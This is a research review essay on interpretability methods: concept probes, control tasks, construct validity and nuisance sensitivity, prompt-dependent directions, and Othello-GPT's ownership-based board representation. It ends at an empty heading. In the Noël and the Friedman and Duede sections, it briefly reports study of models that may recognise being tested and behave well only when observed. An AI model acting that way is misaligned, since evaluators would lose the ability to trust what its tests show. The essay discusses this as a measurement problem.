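An activation can be wrong only if it is about something definite, and philosophers have long argued over how to establish what a frog's brain signals are about. A frog snaps at small dark things that move across its view. In a pond, most of these are flies, which are food. For this frog, the concepts "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" are coextensive, meaning they apply to the same things. A probe trained on the frog's brain signals would score equally well with any of the three labels. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty for a type of neuron whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

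As with Priestley and Lavoisier, the useful cases are those that fit some of the descriptions but not others. A rolling airgun pellet is small, dark and moving, but is neither a fly nor food. A motionless fly fits "fly" and "food" but not "small, dark and moving", and an edible beetle of the right size fits "food" but not "fly". If the frog snaps at the pellet and ignores the motionless fly, its response depends on size, colour and movement.

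Someone who favours "food" can reply that the frog mistook the pellet for food. The experiment shows which objects set off the response, but not which of those responses are errors. According to the teleological theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, what a mental state is about depends partly on functions, such as the function of the system that uses it. Frogs whose signals were better guides to food left more offspring, so on this view the signal is plausibly about food and the response to the pellet is a mistake. *How Frogs See the World* instead judges a description by whether it fits the best scientific explanation of the animal's behaviour. It rejects "frog food" by this test and argues that the description has to include being small, dark and moving.

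The second approach suits an evaluator better because she usually wants to predict what a model will do with new inputs. In a neural network, training takes the place of natural selection. If training preserved a direction because it helped the network label horses, then under a theory based on functions it might count as representing horses even if it responded only to grassy fields.

Harding's conditions do not determine which candidate is right either. Her test of use requires removing the information about food while leaving the information about small dark moving things intact, which is impossible if the frog has a single signal. Evidence from learning might help. If a frog stopped snapping at pellets after swallowing a few but kept snapping at flies, it would be drawing a finer distinction than "small dark moving thing".

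The same reasoning applies to language models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks could also respond this way, so researchers checked that the feature's strongest responses occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present. When they amplified the feature, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers, even naming it as the highest-calorie food at McDonald's. These results make it unlikely that the feature represents bridges or famous landmarks in general, but they are weaker evidence against a concept that picks out the same object, such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco".

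### Unit tests for concepts

In programming, a unit test is a short automatic check that one part of a program does what its specification requires. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) wrote four such tests for concepts, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's theory that complex concepts are built from simpler ones.

They generated pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of smooth-edged ovals. They ran the pictures through five image networks, three of them pretrained on large collections of other images. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' outputs to name each picture's class.

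The first test was whether the answers depended on the right visual properties. Lovering and Pavlick used pairs of pictures that differed in only one of these, such as shape, and the classifiers were right about 98 percent of the time. They then made the task harder by giving each class its own colour in training. When 99 percent of the training pictures had their class's colour, the pretrained networks still scored 75 percent on pictures that broke this link, where guessing would score 5.6 percent. When the link was perfect, "dax" and its colour picked out the same training pictures, just as "fly" and "small dark moving thing" pick out the same things in the pond. On new pictures that broke the link, the networks went by shape rather than colour about half the time.

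Lovering and Pavlick also tested whether a detector for "vertical", trained on one class, worked on classes not used in its training. Accuracy was about 75 percent, and higher when the training covered more classes. They also tried to remove one property, such as layout, while leaving the others readable, and mostly succeeded.

The last test was whether the classifiers used these properties to name the class. If a classifier uses layout, removing the information about layout should make it confuse classes that differ only in layout. All the networks failed this test. The layout detector could no longer find the layout, but the classifier still got the layout right far more often than chance. There was therefore good evidence that the networks encoded the properties, but not that the classifiers used them. The networks may encode "dax" as a whole alongside its parts, so that the classifier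 never needs the parts. Or the removal may have been incomplete, since it deleted only the most prominent direction for each property, and deleting more directions damaged everything. Lovering and Pavlick accept that their test cannot distinguish a flaw in the network from a flaw in the removal.

They also asked 150 people to sort the pictures. The majority answer agreed with the official label only 63 percent of the time, largely because fuzzy edges were hard to see. Lovering and Pavlick reply that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk can still have the concept of a cat. This is reasonable, but it means that a network can match a human-written definition more closely than people do. An evaluator who claims a match has to say whether the model matches the definition or the way people actually sort.

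### Do human tasks require human concepts?

A popular argument would make most of this testing unnecessary. According to this argument, networks must have developed the same concepts as people, because networks now do things that only people could do before, and people do them by using concepts. Many researchers add that the concepts are stored in individual units.

Freiesleben accepts that networks perform well, but he thinks their success doesn't show how they do it. A network that tells sweaters from shoes could use their defining shapes or other clues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use reliable clues that people ignore, such as a texture typical of sweaters, or coincidental patterns in the data, such as the background.

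Freiesleben finds evidence for several of these. Developers often take a network trained for one task and adapt it to another with little new data, which would not work if it had learned only accidents of the first data set. TCAV results suggest that some of what networks learn corresponds to human concepts, such as the colours of fire engines. But adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a panda can make a classifier label it a gibbon, so the classifier must rely on something people do not. He cites research suggesting that such patterns are often genuinely predictive. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that far more of the useful concepts are non-human than human.

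Freiesleben is more sceptical about single units. He says part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and if removing or altering it changes how the concept affects the network's predictions. In one network that Bau and colleagues dissected, up to 37 units matched "airplane". In their follow-up work, removing units lowered accuracy on the affected class by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in an extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence that those units don't represent the concept. It may equally mean that the network spreads the concept over many units, which he also considers possible.

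The popular argument does establish that a network that labels sweaters accurately must carry and use information that separates them from the other things in its test. But the network may have no concept of a sleeve, and it may disagree with people about whether a garment unlike any in the data is a sweater.

### Proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, thinks networks develop substructures that function like concepts in some tasks, but he hesitates to call them concepts. He defines a functional concept proxy as something that fills the same causal roles as a concept throughout a certain set of tasks but fails to do so in some task outside that set.

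The definition depends on what concepts do in animals and people. Boge borrows an example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. The first dog seems able to combine its representations of particular animals with its representations of what they can be, such as a partner or a threat. People can also enrich a concept by connecting it with new ones, as biology students do when they learn what "epigenetics" covers. A network's proxy for "dog" might lack a connection to legs, fur and ears. The network could still label photographs well but fail at a new task that needed that connection.

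In terms of the three grades, a proxy has presence and use, but it matches the human concept only within a set of tasks. This description is useful to an evaluator because she has to name the tasks to apply it. It is also very permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", although the door's designers put it there and networks can develop proxies by themselves.

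His reasons for withholding the word "concept" may not last. One is that he doubts training a network towards a single fixed objective can produce concepts flexible enough for a changing environment. But he expected that models combining several kinds of input would make it easier to justify using the word, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature already responds to both text and pictures.

A proxy may be something people have no concept of. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around him, and researchers use his name for models that succeed by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. Boge worries about an "actually smart Hans", a network that succeeds by finding a real pattern that people cannot recognise. His main example is AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In a 2020 competition, its predictions came within experimental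 accuracy in two thirds of cases, but biologists did not learn directly from this how a protein's sequence determines its structure. An evaluator who counts only human concepts will underestimate what such a network has learned.

### The same complaint in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had this argument about brains before it arose about language models. György Buzsáki objects that his colleagues take terms such as attention, memory and emotion from psychology and then search the brain for what corresponds to each. Many of these terms were in use before anyone had recorded from a neuron, and the brain need not divide its work along the same lines. He would first study what brain circuits do and then ask which terms fit.

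Russell Poldrack criticises a related habit, reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that the person is in the mental state that studies have linked to the region. This inference is weaker the more often the region is active in other states. Suppose the region is active in 80 percent of experiments on fear and 40 percent of other experiments. If the probability of fear was 50 percent beforehand, activity in the region raises it only to 80/(80 + 40), or two in three. An evaluator who sees a "fear" feature active in a language model needs the same two rates for that feature, and can't get them from its name.

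Buzsáki objects to the categories themselves, so better statistics would not answer his objection. If the brain has no single process corresponding to "attention", activity in a region could predict the label very well in psychologists' usual experiments even though the region is doing something else.

### Starting from behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, want to judge models by their behavior in many different settings. They follow a 2017 critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone studying an ostrich feather in isolation would discover that flight exists. Biologists have to see birds flying before they can ask what feathers contribute.

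Friedman and Duede would regard presence as weak evidence, because a probe for truth might instead be tracking what experts widely believe. Evidence of use would not satisfy them either, because behaviour can be guided by belief or by what philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer, for example, may work on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. Belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across settings, whereas acceptance shifts with the stakes. To tell them apart in a model, an evaluator would have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch how the model behaves. Friedman and Duede propose varying the training, the prompts, the tools available to the model and the earlier conversation. They would test for a match in the same way, though they think many practical questions can be answered without deciding whether a model has mental states at all.

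Friedman and Duede's case is strong for belief, desire and intention, which are partly patterns of behaviour. It is weaker for "plural" or "oval", where one well-chosen intervention can be very informative. Behavioural evidence can also be ambiguous, since two different categories can produce the same behaviour in every setting an evaluator has tried. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being observed. They still want to study internals, but with hypotheses drawn from observed behaviour.

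### Concepts as part of a shared activity

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, question whether a model contains anything for the three grades to measure. They argue that the objects we explain arise through interaction. A piece of wood and metal is a hammer to us because we have hammered, watched others do it and learned what hammers are for. On this view, a model does not contain fully formed concepts that someone could find.

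They warn of what the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls inscription errors, in which a researcher imposes her own categories on what she studies and then mistakes them for a discovery, much as the Whig historians Butterfield criticized did. Their example is research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, on how a model works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. To make the result readable, the researchers grouped features by hand under names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Even so, they got satisfactory diagrams for only about 35 percent of prompts.

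By this argument, finding that a concept is present and used would show how well the researcher's categories fit a simplified substitute for the model. Pafla and colleagues accept that such substitutes help with debugging. They would look for a match in practice, by asking whether people and the system can act on the concept together. They imagine a clinic that uses a simple rule to score patients with chest pain. A raised level of troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, adds one point. A nurse can change that entry and know exactly how it will affect the score. But when a doctor asks a chatbot what would happen if only the troponin changed, it answers that this depends on the overall picture.

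Inscription errors are a real danger, and Network Dissection's fixed list of labels makes them more likely. But a researcher who imposes her categories on a network does not always find them there. Lovering and Pavlick built their own categories into the pictures, the classifiers and the tests, and every network still failed the test of use. In the clinic example, the scoring rule gives the nurse everything that Pafla and colleagues ask for, but all it contains about troponin is a number to add, so the example also measures something other than a shared concept.

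## Reading a concept from activations and checking what the score measures

Presence is the easiest grade of sharing to test, because the label only has to be decodable, meaning a probe can predict it better than chance on new examples. Establishing what the probe's score measures is harder, and depends on how the researcher built the examples and which alternative explanations she ruled out.

### From a concept to a probe

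The researcher first decides what counts as an example of the concept and what does not. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) defined ambition, investigation, democracy and envy, each by a set of features. They gave each definition to a language model, GPT-4o, which wrote some examples with the concept and others without it.

The main danger at this stage is label leakage, where something other than the concept reveals the label. If all the examples of ambition were job applications and all the others were recipes, a probe could separate them without any information about ambition. To limit this, Abdelwahab and colleagues collected 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books, to use as templates. GPT-4o wrote two examples for each template it used, both copying the template's sentence structure. In one pair, the example of ambition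 has Jake announcing confidently that he aims to reach a million followers this year, while the other example has Sarah posting with certainty that she needs the followers to see something.

GPT-4o did not always produce what the prompt asked for, so the researchers also used it as a classifier to relabel every example. They refined the classification prompt until GPT-4o agreed with human labels more than 90 percent of the time on at least 360 examples. They kept only the pairs whose two examples received opposite labels, which left between 8,296 and 15,350 examples per concept.

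The next step is to run the examples through the model under study and record its activations at one layer. The researcher can use the activation for the last token or the average over all tokens. She sets some examples aside for testing and fits a linear probe to the rest:

$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $p(h)$ is the probability that the concept is present. If $w$ is (2, −1, 0.5), $b$ is −0.5 and $h$ is (1, 0.4, 0.6), the sum in the exponent is 2 − 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.4, and the probe gives a probability of about 0.80. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring these probabilities close to the labels, and the resulting $w$ is the probe's direction.

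A simpler way to get a direction is to subtract the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that the resulting direction can separate the two classes poorly if activations within each class also vary a lot along it.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on the examples she set aside. She can report accuracy or AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

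In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the ambition probe classified 91 percent of test examples correctly at layer 15, but a probe trained on the average of the word vectors entering the first layer classified 87 percent correctly. The model has not yet combined the words at that stage, so most of the labels can be predicted from vocabulary alone, despite the matched templates.

Abdelwahab and colleagues then generated longer texts, 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed the concept. A probe applied to the average activation over all the words so far could not track ambition, but the score of a probe applied to the latest word rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell again afterwards. The latest activation therefore reflects the story's most recent content, though recent vocabulary could produce the same pattern. Testing on held-out examples does not rule this out,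 because the same generator wrote the training and test sets, so any leak in one is probably in the other.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough data can also score highly by memorising which words have which label, even if the model does not represent the label in any convenient form. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used activations from the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag.

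Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task with random tags. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech is no reason to prefer it, since it could also memorise most of the random tags.

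Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) define decodability as selectivity when they follow twelve concepts through a model's training.

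A probe's accuracy on a control task depends on the activations as well as the probe, because activations that clearly identify each word make random tags easy to learn. High accuracy therefore does not always mean that the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74 percent on random tags, which made it look less selective than its rivals, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

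A control task also catches only the shortcut that its designer anticipated. Hewitt and Liang controlled for word identity, while *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position. Its probes predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning will help when copied into a run where the model answers directly. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting how early an activation came. The control shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, which preserves the link between position and label but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 main probes outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

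In a different check, Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels and tested them on the real ones. Accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which they took as evidence that the original probes had not learned the concepts by themselves. But a probe trained on shuffled labels learns nothing that could help on the real test, so accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the original probe relied on ambition, vocabulary or memorised examples. Their other check, reducing the ambition probe from 4,096 weights to 40, is more informative. The smaller probe had little room for memorising, and it was still right 78 percent of the time at layer 15.

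### Two scores with the same ranking

A selective probe can still measure the wrong concept. Suppose a researcher wants a score for whether a restaurant review praises the service. This is her target, $T$, which is 1 for praise and 0 for criticism. Reviewers who like the service tend to like the food as well, so their opinion of the food is a nuisance, $N$, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the target but correlated with it in the data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) compares a score equal to $T$ with one that adds a fraction of $N$. If the fraction is one half, the four possible kinds of review score as follows:

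| Service | Food | $T$ | $T + 0.5N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |
| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |

With $T + 0.5N$, the lowest score for good service is 1 and the highest for bad service is 0.5. Like $T$, it ranks every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But if a review is rewritten to praise the food instead of criticising it, with the comments on service unchanged, $T$ stays the same and $T + 0.5N$ rises by 0.5. A larger test set would not reveal this difference, because both scores perfectly rank any mixture of these four kinds of review.

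Psychologists faced this problem long ago with tests of intelligence and personality. Construct validity is their term for the degree to which a score measures the concept it is named after. Convergent evidence for it shows that the score changes when the concept does. Discriminant evidence, which a probe's AUROC does not provide, shows that the score does not depend on a related concept once the target concept is held fixed.

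### How much equally accurate probes can differ

Klein looked for this problem in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using four combinations of target and nuisance. For each combination, Klein fitted 70 standard linear probes, varying the fitting method, settings and layer. Klein repeated this with training texts in which the target and the nuisance agreed 90, 70 or 50 percent of the time, with 50 percent meaning they are unrelated.

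The test changed only the nuisance in a text and measured how far the probe's score moved. People had already written suitable edits for the restaurant reviews, and a language model proposed edits for the other texts. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, the model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name. In Amazon product reviews, it added or removed either a negation, for example by changing "doesn't work" to "fails", or a reference to the writer, for example by changing "Would recommend" to "I would recommend".

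Two language models then judged every pair of texts without being told which text was edited or which attribute was supposed to have changed. An edit counted only if both judges found the target unchanged, no other major change in meaning, and no loss of fluency. The nuisance also had to have changed, which Klein checked with a word list for the Amazon reviews and with the judges for the rest. As a baseline, Klein used placebo edits that replaced neutral words with synonyms.

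Nuisance sensitivity is the average change in the score after such an edit, divided by the average gap in score between the two target classes. The score $T + 0.5N$ has a sensitivity of 0.5. A sensitivity of 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target. The table gives the range of sensitivities among probes that were trained on texts with 90 percent agreement and were statistically equivalent to the most accurate probe, within 0.01 AUROC.

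| Target | Nuisance | Edits accepted | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| service sentiment | food sentiment | 41% of 210 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| surgeon or nurse | gender | 93% of 1,561 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| negative product review | negation | 58% of 1,427 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| negative product review | first person | 68% of 1,083 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

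For some of the restaurant probes, rewriting what a review said about the food moved the "service" score most of the way to the other class. The best Qwen probe in that setting had an AUROC of 0.966, which most researchers would consider excellent. For the biographies, 65 of the 70 Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, at 0.998, so accuracy could not be used to choose between a probe with a sensitivity of 0.09 and one with 0.42. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06.

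Small differences in accuracy did not show which probes were less sensitive to the nuisance either, since the more accurate probes were less sensitive in some settings and more sensitive in others. Convergent evidence also failed to distinguish the restaurant probes that responded to the food from those that did not, because all the highly accurate ones responded strongly to edits of the service.

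In the two Amazon settings, the probes' sensitivity to a nuisance evidently came from the correlation in their own training data. In ordinary reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person references are equally common in both. If the probes had picked up a nuisance because of its natural link with the target, they should have been more sensitive to negation. But after training on texts where each nuisance had the same artificial correlation with the target, they were more sensitive to first-person references.

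Training on texts in which target and nuisance were unrelated removed most of the effect. In the biographies and Amazon reviews, the average shift was within 0.08 of zero for all the most accurate probes. More of the effect remained in the restaurant reviews. For Qwen, a food edit still typically moved the service score by 0.25 in one direction or the other, compared with 0.06 for a placebo edit, although the placebo edits were also smaller. The model's directions for service and food point largely the same way, and Klein suggests that this overlap is a second source of sensitivity. The model may partly encode a general approval of the restaurant, in which case an evaluator who tests only for "service" would be relying on a distinction that the model does not fully make.

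Researchers often cannot get balanced training data, so Klein also tested a better way of choosing among probes. The researcher picks the probe that best ranks the target on examples where target and nuisance disagree, such as reviews of good service and bad food, rather than the most accurate probe overall. This requires labels for the nuisance but no edited texts. With standard probes, it reduced the sensitivity of the chosen restaurant probe for Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54. When Klein added probes fitted after removing the nuisance's direction from the activations, the figure fell to 0.34, and for the biographies it fell from 0.22 to 0.03. Sensitivity fell in all four settings and both models, while AUROC dropped by at most 0.007 on average. The disagreeing examples are not a sufficient test alone, because a score that reversed the nuisance would rank them perfectly.

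The judging is the weakest part of the evidence. The two judges agreed only poorly to moderately. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, 94 percent of the accepted edits were correct, compared with 83 percent of all edits, but the judges rejected half of the correct ones. Two other language models rated 12 to 22 percent of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong, for instance because the edit had changed the strength of the opinion. Still, the ranking of the probes changed little under looser or stricter filters. It is less clear how far the results extend, since Klein tested only linear probes on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters.

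### Directions that depend on the prompt

A nuisance can also enter through the prompt. Some researchers want to know whether a language model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, because a model that did so might behave well only during tests. They compute a direction as the difference between the average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and those on prompts that read like ordinary use. They then compare how well this direction separates new examples in models of different sizes. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) varied only the wording of these prompts.

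Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six ways to present it as ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions fitted on different tasks with the same pair of wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles. Directions from different pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.37, or an angle of about 68 degrees.

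The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four Qwen2.5 models, one pair of wordings gave a correlation of +0.94 between size and score. Changing only the ordinary-use wording gave −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign, and both results fall within Noël's range. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair's trend largely reappeared on separate halves of the test items, and two other model families also gave both positive and negative correlations.

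A classifier that only counted words could also separate "testing" examples from "deployment" examples with an AUROC of 0.993, because the testing examples were artificial multiple-choice questions and the deployment examples were real user requests. Noël also took the direction from one of the earlier studies and scrambled the labels that defined it. The scrambled directions reached between 70 and 116 percent of the study's published scores. Noël concludes that this method cannot compare models, not that models lack a representation of being tested. A fair comparison would need about nine pairs of wordings, even on generous assumptions about how much the models differ.

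### Recovering concepts with known labels

Different fitting methods can also give different answers for the same labels. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five methods for finding the directions that encode a concept. They tested how well a probe could read the concept from those directions alone, and how well it could read the concept after those directions were removed. They repeated both tests on a second concept to see whether the directions also carried other information and whether removing them damaged it.

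Logistic regression and LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts, each found a direction for gender in the language model BERT's activations on biographies. Gender was as readable from either direction alone as from the full activation. Removing the LEACE direction left almost no readable information about gender, but removing the regression direction left a great deal. BERT therefore encodes gender redundantly, and a standard probe finds only one of several directions from which gender can be read. This redundancy could explain why Lovering and Pavlick's classifiers still recognised a layout after the layout detector had failed.

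LEACE was the best method overall, but it also left information behind on new data. In a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues estimated directions for the speaker's identity from 40 voices, and these worked poorly for 40 other voices. Using 1,172 voices helped only a little unless they also allowed many more directions, which picked up information about the sounds being spoken. A small set of directions was enough to represent the sounds well. It may therefore be reasonable to look for a small set of directions for some human categories but not others.

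Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter, and controlled how strongly two of these were correlated. They compared probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two small language models. Probes matched the true labels best until the correlation passed 0.9, though their performance began to decline above 0.5. This favours probes when a researcher already knows which concept to look for. The autoencoders' features mostly tracked one concept each, but the autoencoders typically spread a concept over about ten features.

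Mueller and colleagues then increased the feature that best matched each concept and measured what else changed. With one common type of autoencoder, the combined effects on other concepts averaged roughly three to four times the intended effect. So a feature that correlates with only one concept can still influence several. The researchers measured these effects with probes at the final layer rather than in generated text, and their artificial sentences involved only four concepts, so the size of the problem in ordinary use is uncertain.

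### What a probe report should contain

A report on a probe for service sentiment should begin with the definition of the concept, the source of the examples and the people or models that labelled them. It should then give the layer, the tokens and the fitting method. These details can affect the scores. Noël tried 12 ways of carrying out one published procedure, all consistent with its description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5 percent of the variation in the scores, far more than the model did.

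Researchers should report the held-out score alongside several comparisons. A control task shows how much the probe could have memorised, and a classifier that only counts words shows how well vocabulary alone predicts the label. If the direction came from contrasting prompts, researchers should report the score for every wording, because an average or a best case hides the variation. They should also remove the direction and report how well another probe can still read the label, since calling it "the" service direction assumes that little information about the label would remain.

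Klein recommends naming the plausible nuisances and reporting how the score changes when each one changes and the target does not. If the target is service, the nuisances would include the food, the price and the overall star rating. The researcher should also report a placebo baseline and the correlation between target and nuisance in the training data. If she cannot produce texts edited to change only the nuisance, she can at least report the AUROC on reviews where target and nuisance differ.

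A probe that does well on all these tests supports the claim that service sentiment is decodable and that the score does not depend much on the nuisances tested. The score may still depend on something nobody thought to test, such as whether the reviewer mentions a waiter. Showing that the model uses the sentiment information would require an intervention.

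## Comparing the evaluator's category with rival categories

A probe can also mislead by scoring badly even though the model tracks what the evaluator cares about. The model may hold the information at a different layer, or in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Or the model's distinction may differ from the evaluator's, so that she gives different labels to inputs the model treats alike. More data will not fix that mismatch, because her labels will still follow a category the model does not use.

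She therefore needs rival categories, which are other ways of sorting the same inputs that the model might be using. Suppose she wants to know whether a language model distinguishes questions from other sentences. The model might go by the question mark, by the word order, or by whether the speaker wants to be told something. These usually agree, so she looks for sentences where they do not:

| Sentence | Question mark | Word order of a question | Speaker wants information |
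|---|---|---|---|
| What time is it? | yes | yes | yes |
| Could you close the window? | yes | yes | no |
| You're leaving already? | yes | no | yes |
| Tell me your name. | no | no | yes |

An evaluator who writes this table before running a probe has to define each category precisely enough to label a new sentence, and she can say which result would count against her own category. Ideas for rival categories can come from what the task strictly requires or from units that behave oddly. Both were sources of rivals in the best-known case, a network that learned the board game Othello.

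### Othello: black and white, or mine and yours

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc flips every opposing disc that it encloses in a straight line between itself and another disc of its colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its input was only a sequence of squares, such as C5 followed by E6, with no board, rules or colours.

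The model's top prediction was illegal 93 percent of the time before training and 0.01 percent of the time after training on 20 million games of random legal moves. To check that the model had not memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 percent.

The researchers then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20.4 percent of the time at every layer. The lowest error on an untrained network of the same design was 26.7 percent, so training the network seemed to have added little. But probes with one hidden layer, which can combine the entries of an activation in more complicated ways, reduced the error to 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent for the untrained network. Li and colleagues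 concluded that the model does represent the board, in a form that "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that there was a simpler underlying representation. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding neurons that were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when Black was about to play, and to the opposite colours when White was about to play. These responses were contradictory in terms of colour, but in both cases the neuron was detecting an opponent's disc on D1 and the current player's own disc on E2.

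*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) tested this idea systematically. It kept the model and the linear probe but relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table gives the accuracy at each probe's best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
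|---|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, yours, empty | not tested | 99.6% |

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same figures for the new labels, from 90.8 percent at the first layer to 99.5 percent at the last. It also gives a reason to expect them: the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's.

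Experts had disagreed about the answer beforehand. According to Nanda, the researcher Chris Olah had predicted on record that the non-linear probe was doing its own computation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both studies, had expected the representation to be truly non-linear.

### Why the colour labels flip

Two moves show the problem. These studies use letters for rows and numbers for columns. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which encloses D5 and turns it black. White replies with E6, which encloses E5 and turns it white.

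| Square | After Black's move, White to play | After White's reply, Black to play |
|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| E5 | black, yours | white, yours |

Neither move flipped the disc on D4, but its label changed from "yours" to "mine" because the turn passed to Black. The disc on E5 changed colour but remained "yours".

Suppose the model's activation along some direction is +1 when the disc on D4 is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours". The black disc on D4 gives −1 after the first move and +1 after the second, and a white disc would give the reverse. Over a whole game, both colours produce a mixture of +1 and −1, so a linear probe can't use this direction to tell black from white.

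The same point can be put as a formula. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $s$ be +1 when Black is about to play and −1 when White is. The colour $c$, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = s \cdot m$$

For D4 after the first move, the product of $s$ and $m$ is (−1) × (−1) = +1, which means black. A linear probe can add multiples of $s$ and $m$ but cannot multiply them together. A probe with a hidden layer can, and Nanda guesses that the successful colour probes did this.

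The failed linear probes scored 75 to 80 percent, but they may have learned almost nothing about the colour of the discs. About 53 percent of the squares in the data were empty, and whether a square is empty does not depend on whose turn it is. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc at random would score about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5 percent. Reporting accuracy separately for empty and occupied squares would have shown how much the probes had learned about colour.

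Nanda also ran a more direct test. He trained a probe only on Black's turns, when "black" and "mine" apply to the same discs, then applied it to White's turns, when the two labels are opposites. If the model tracked colour, the probe should still have worked. It worked fairly well only after he swapped its answers for the two kinds of disc, as expected if the model tracked ownership. A probe trained only on White's turns pointed in nearly the opposite direction to the first.

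### An intervention that could not tell them apart

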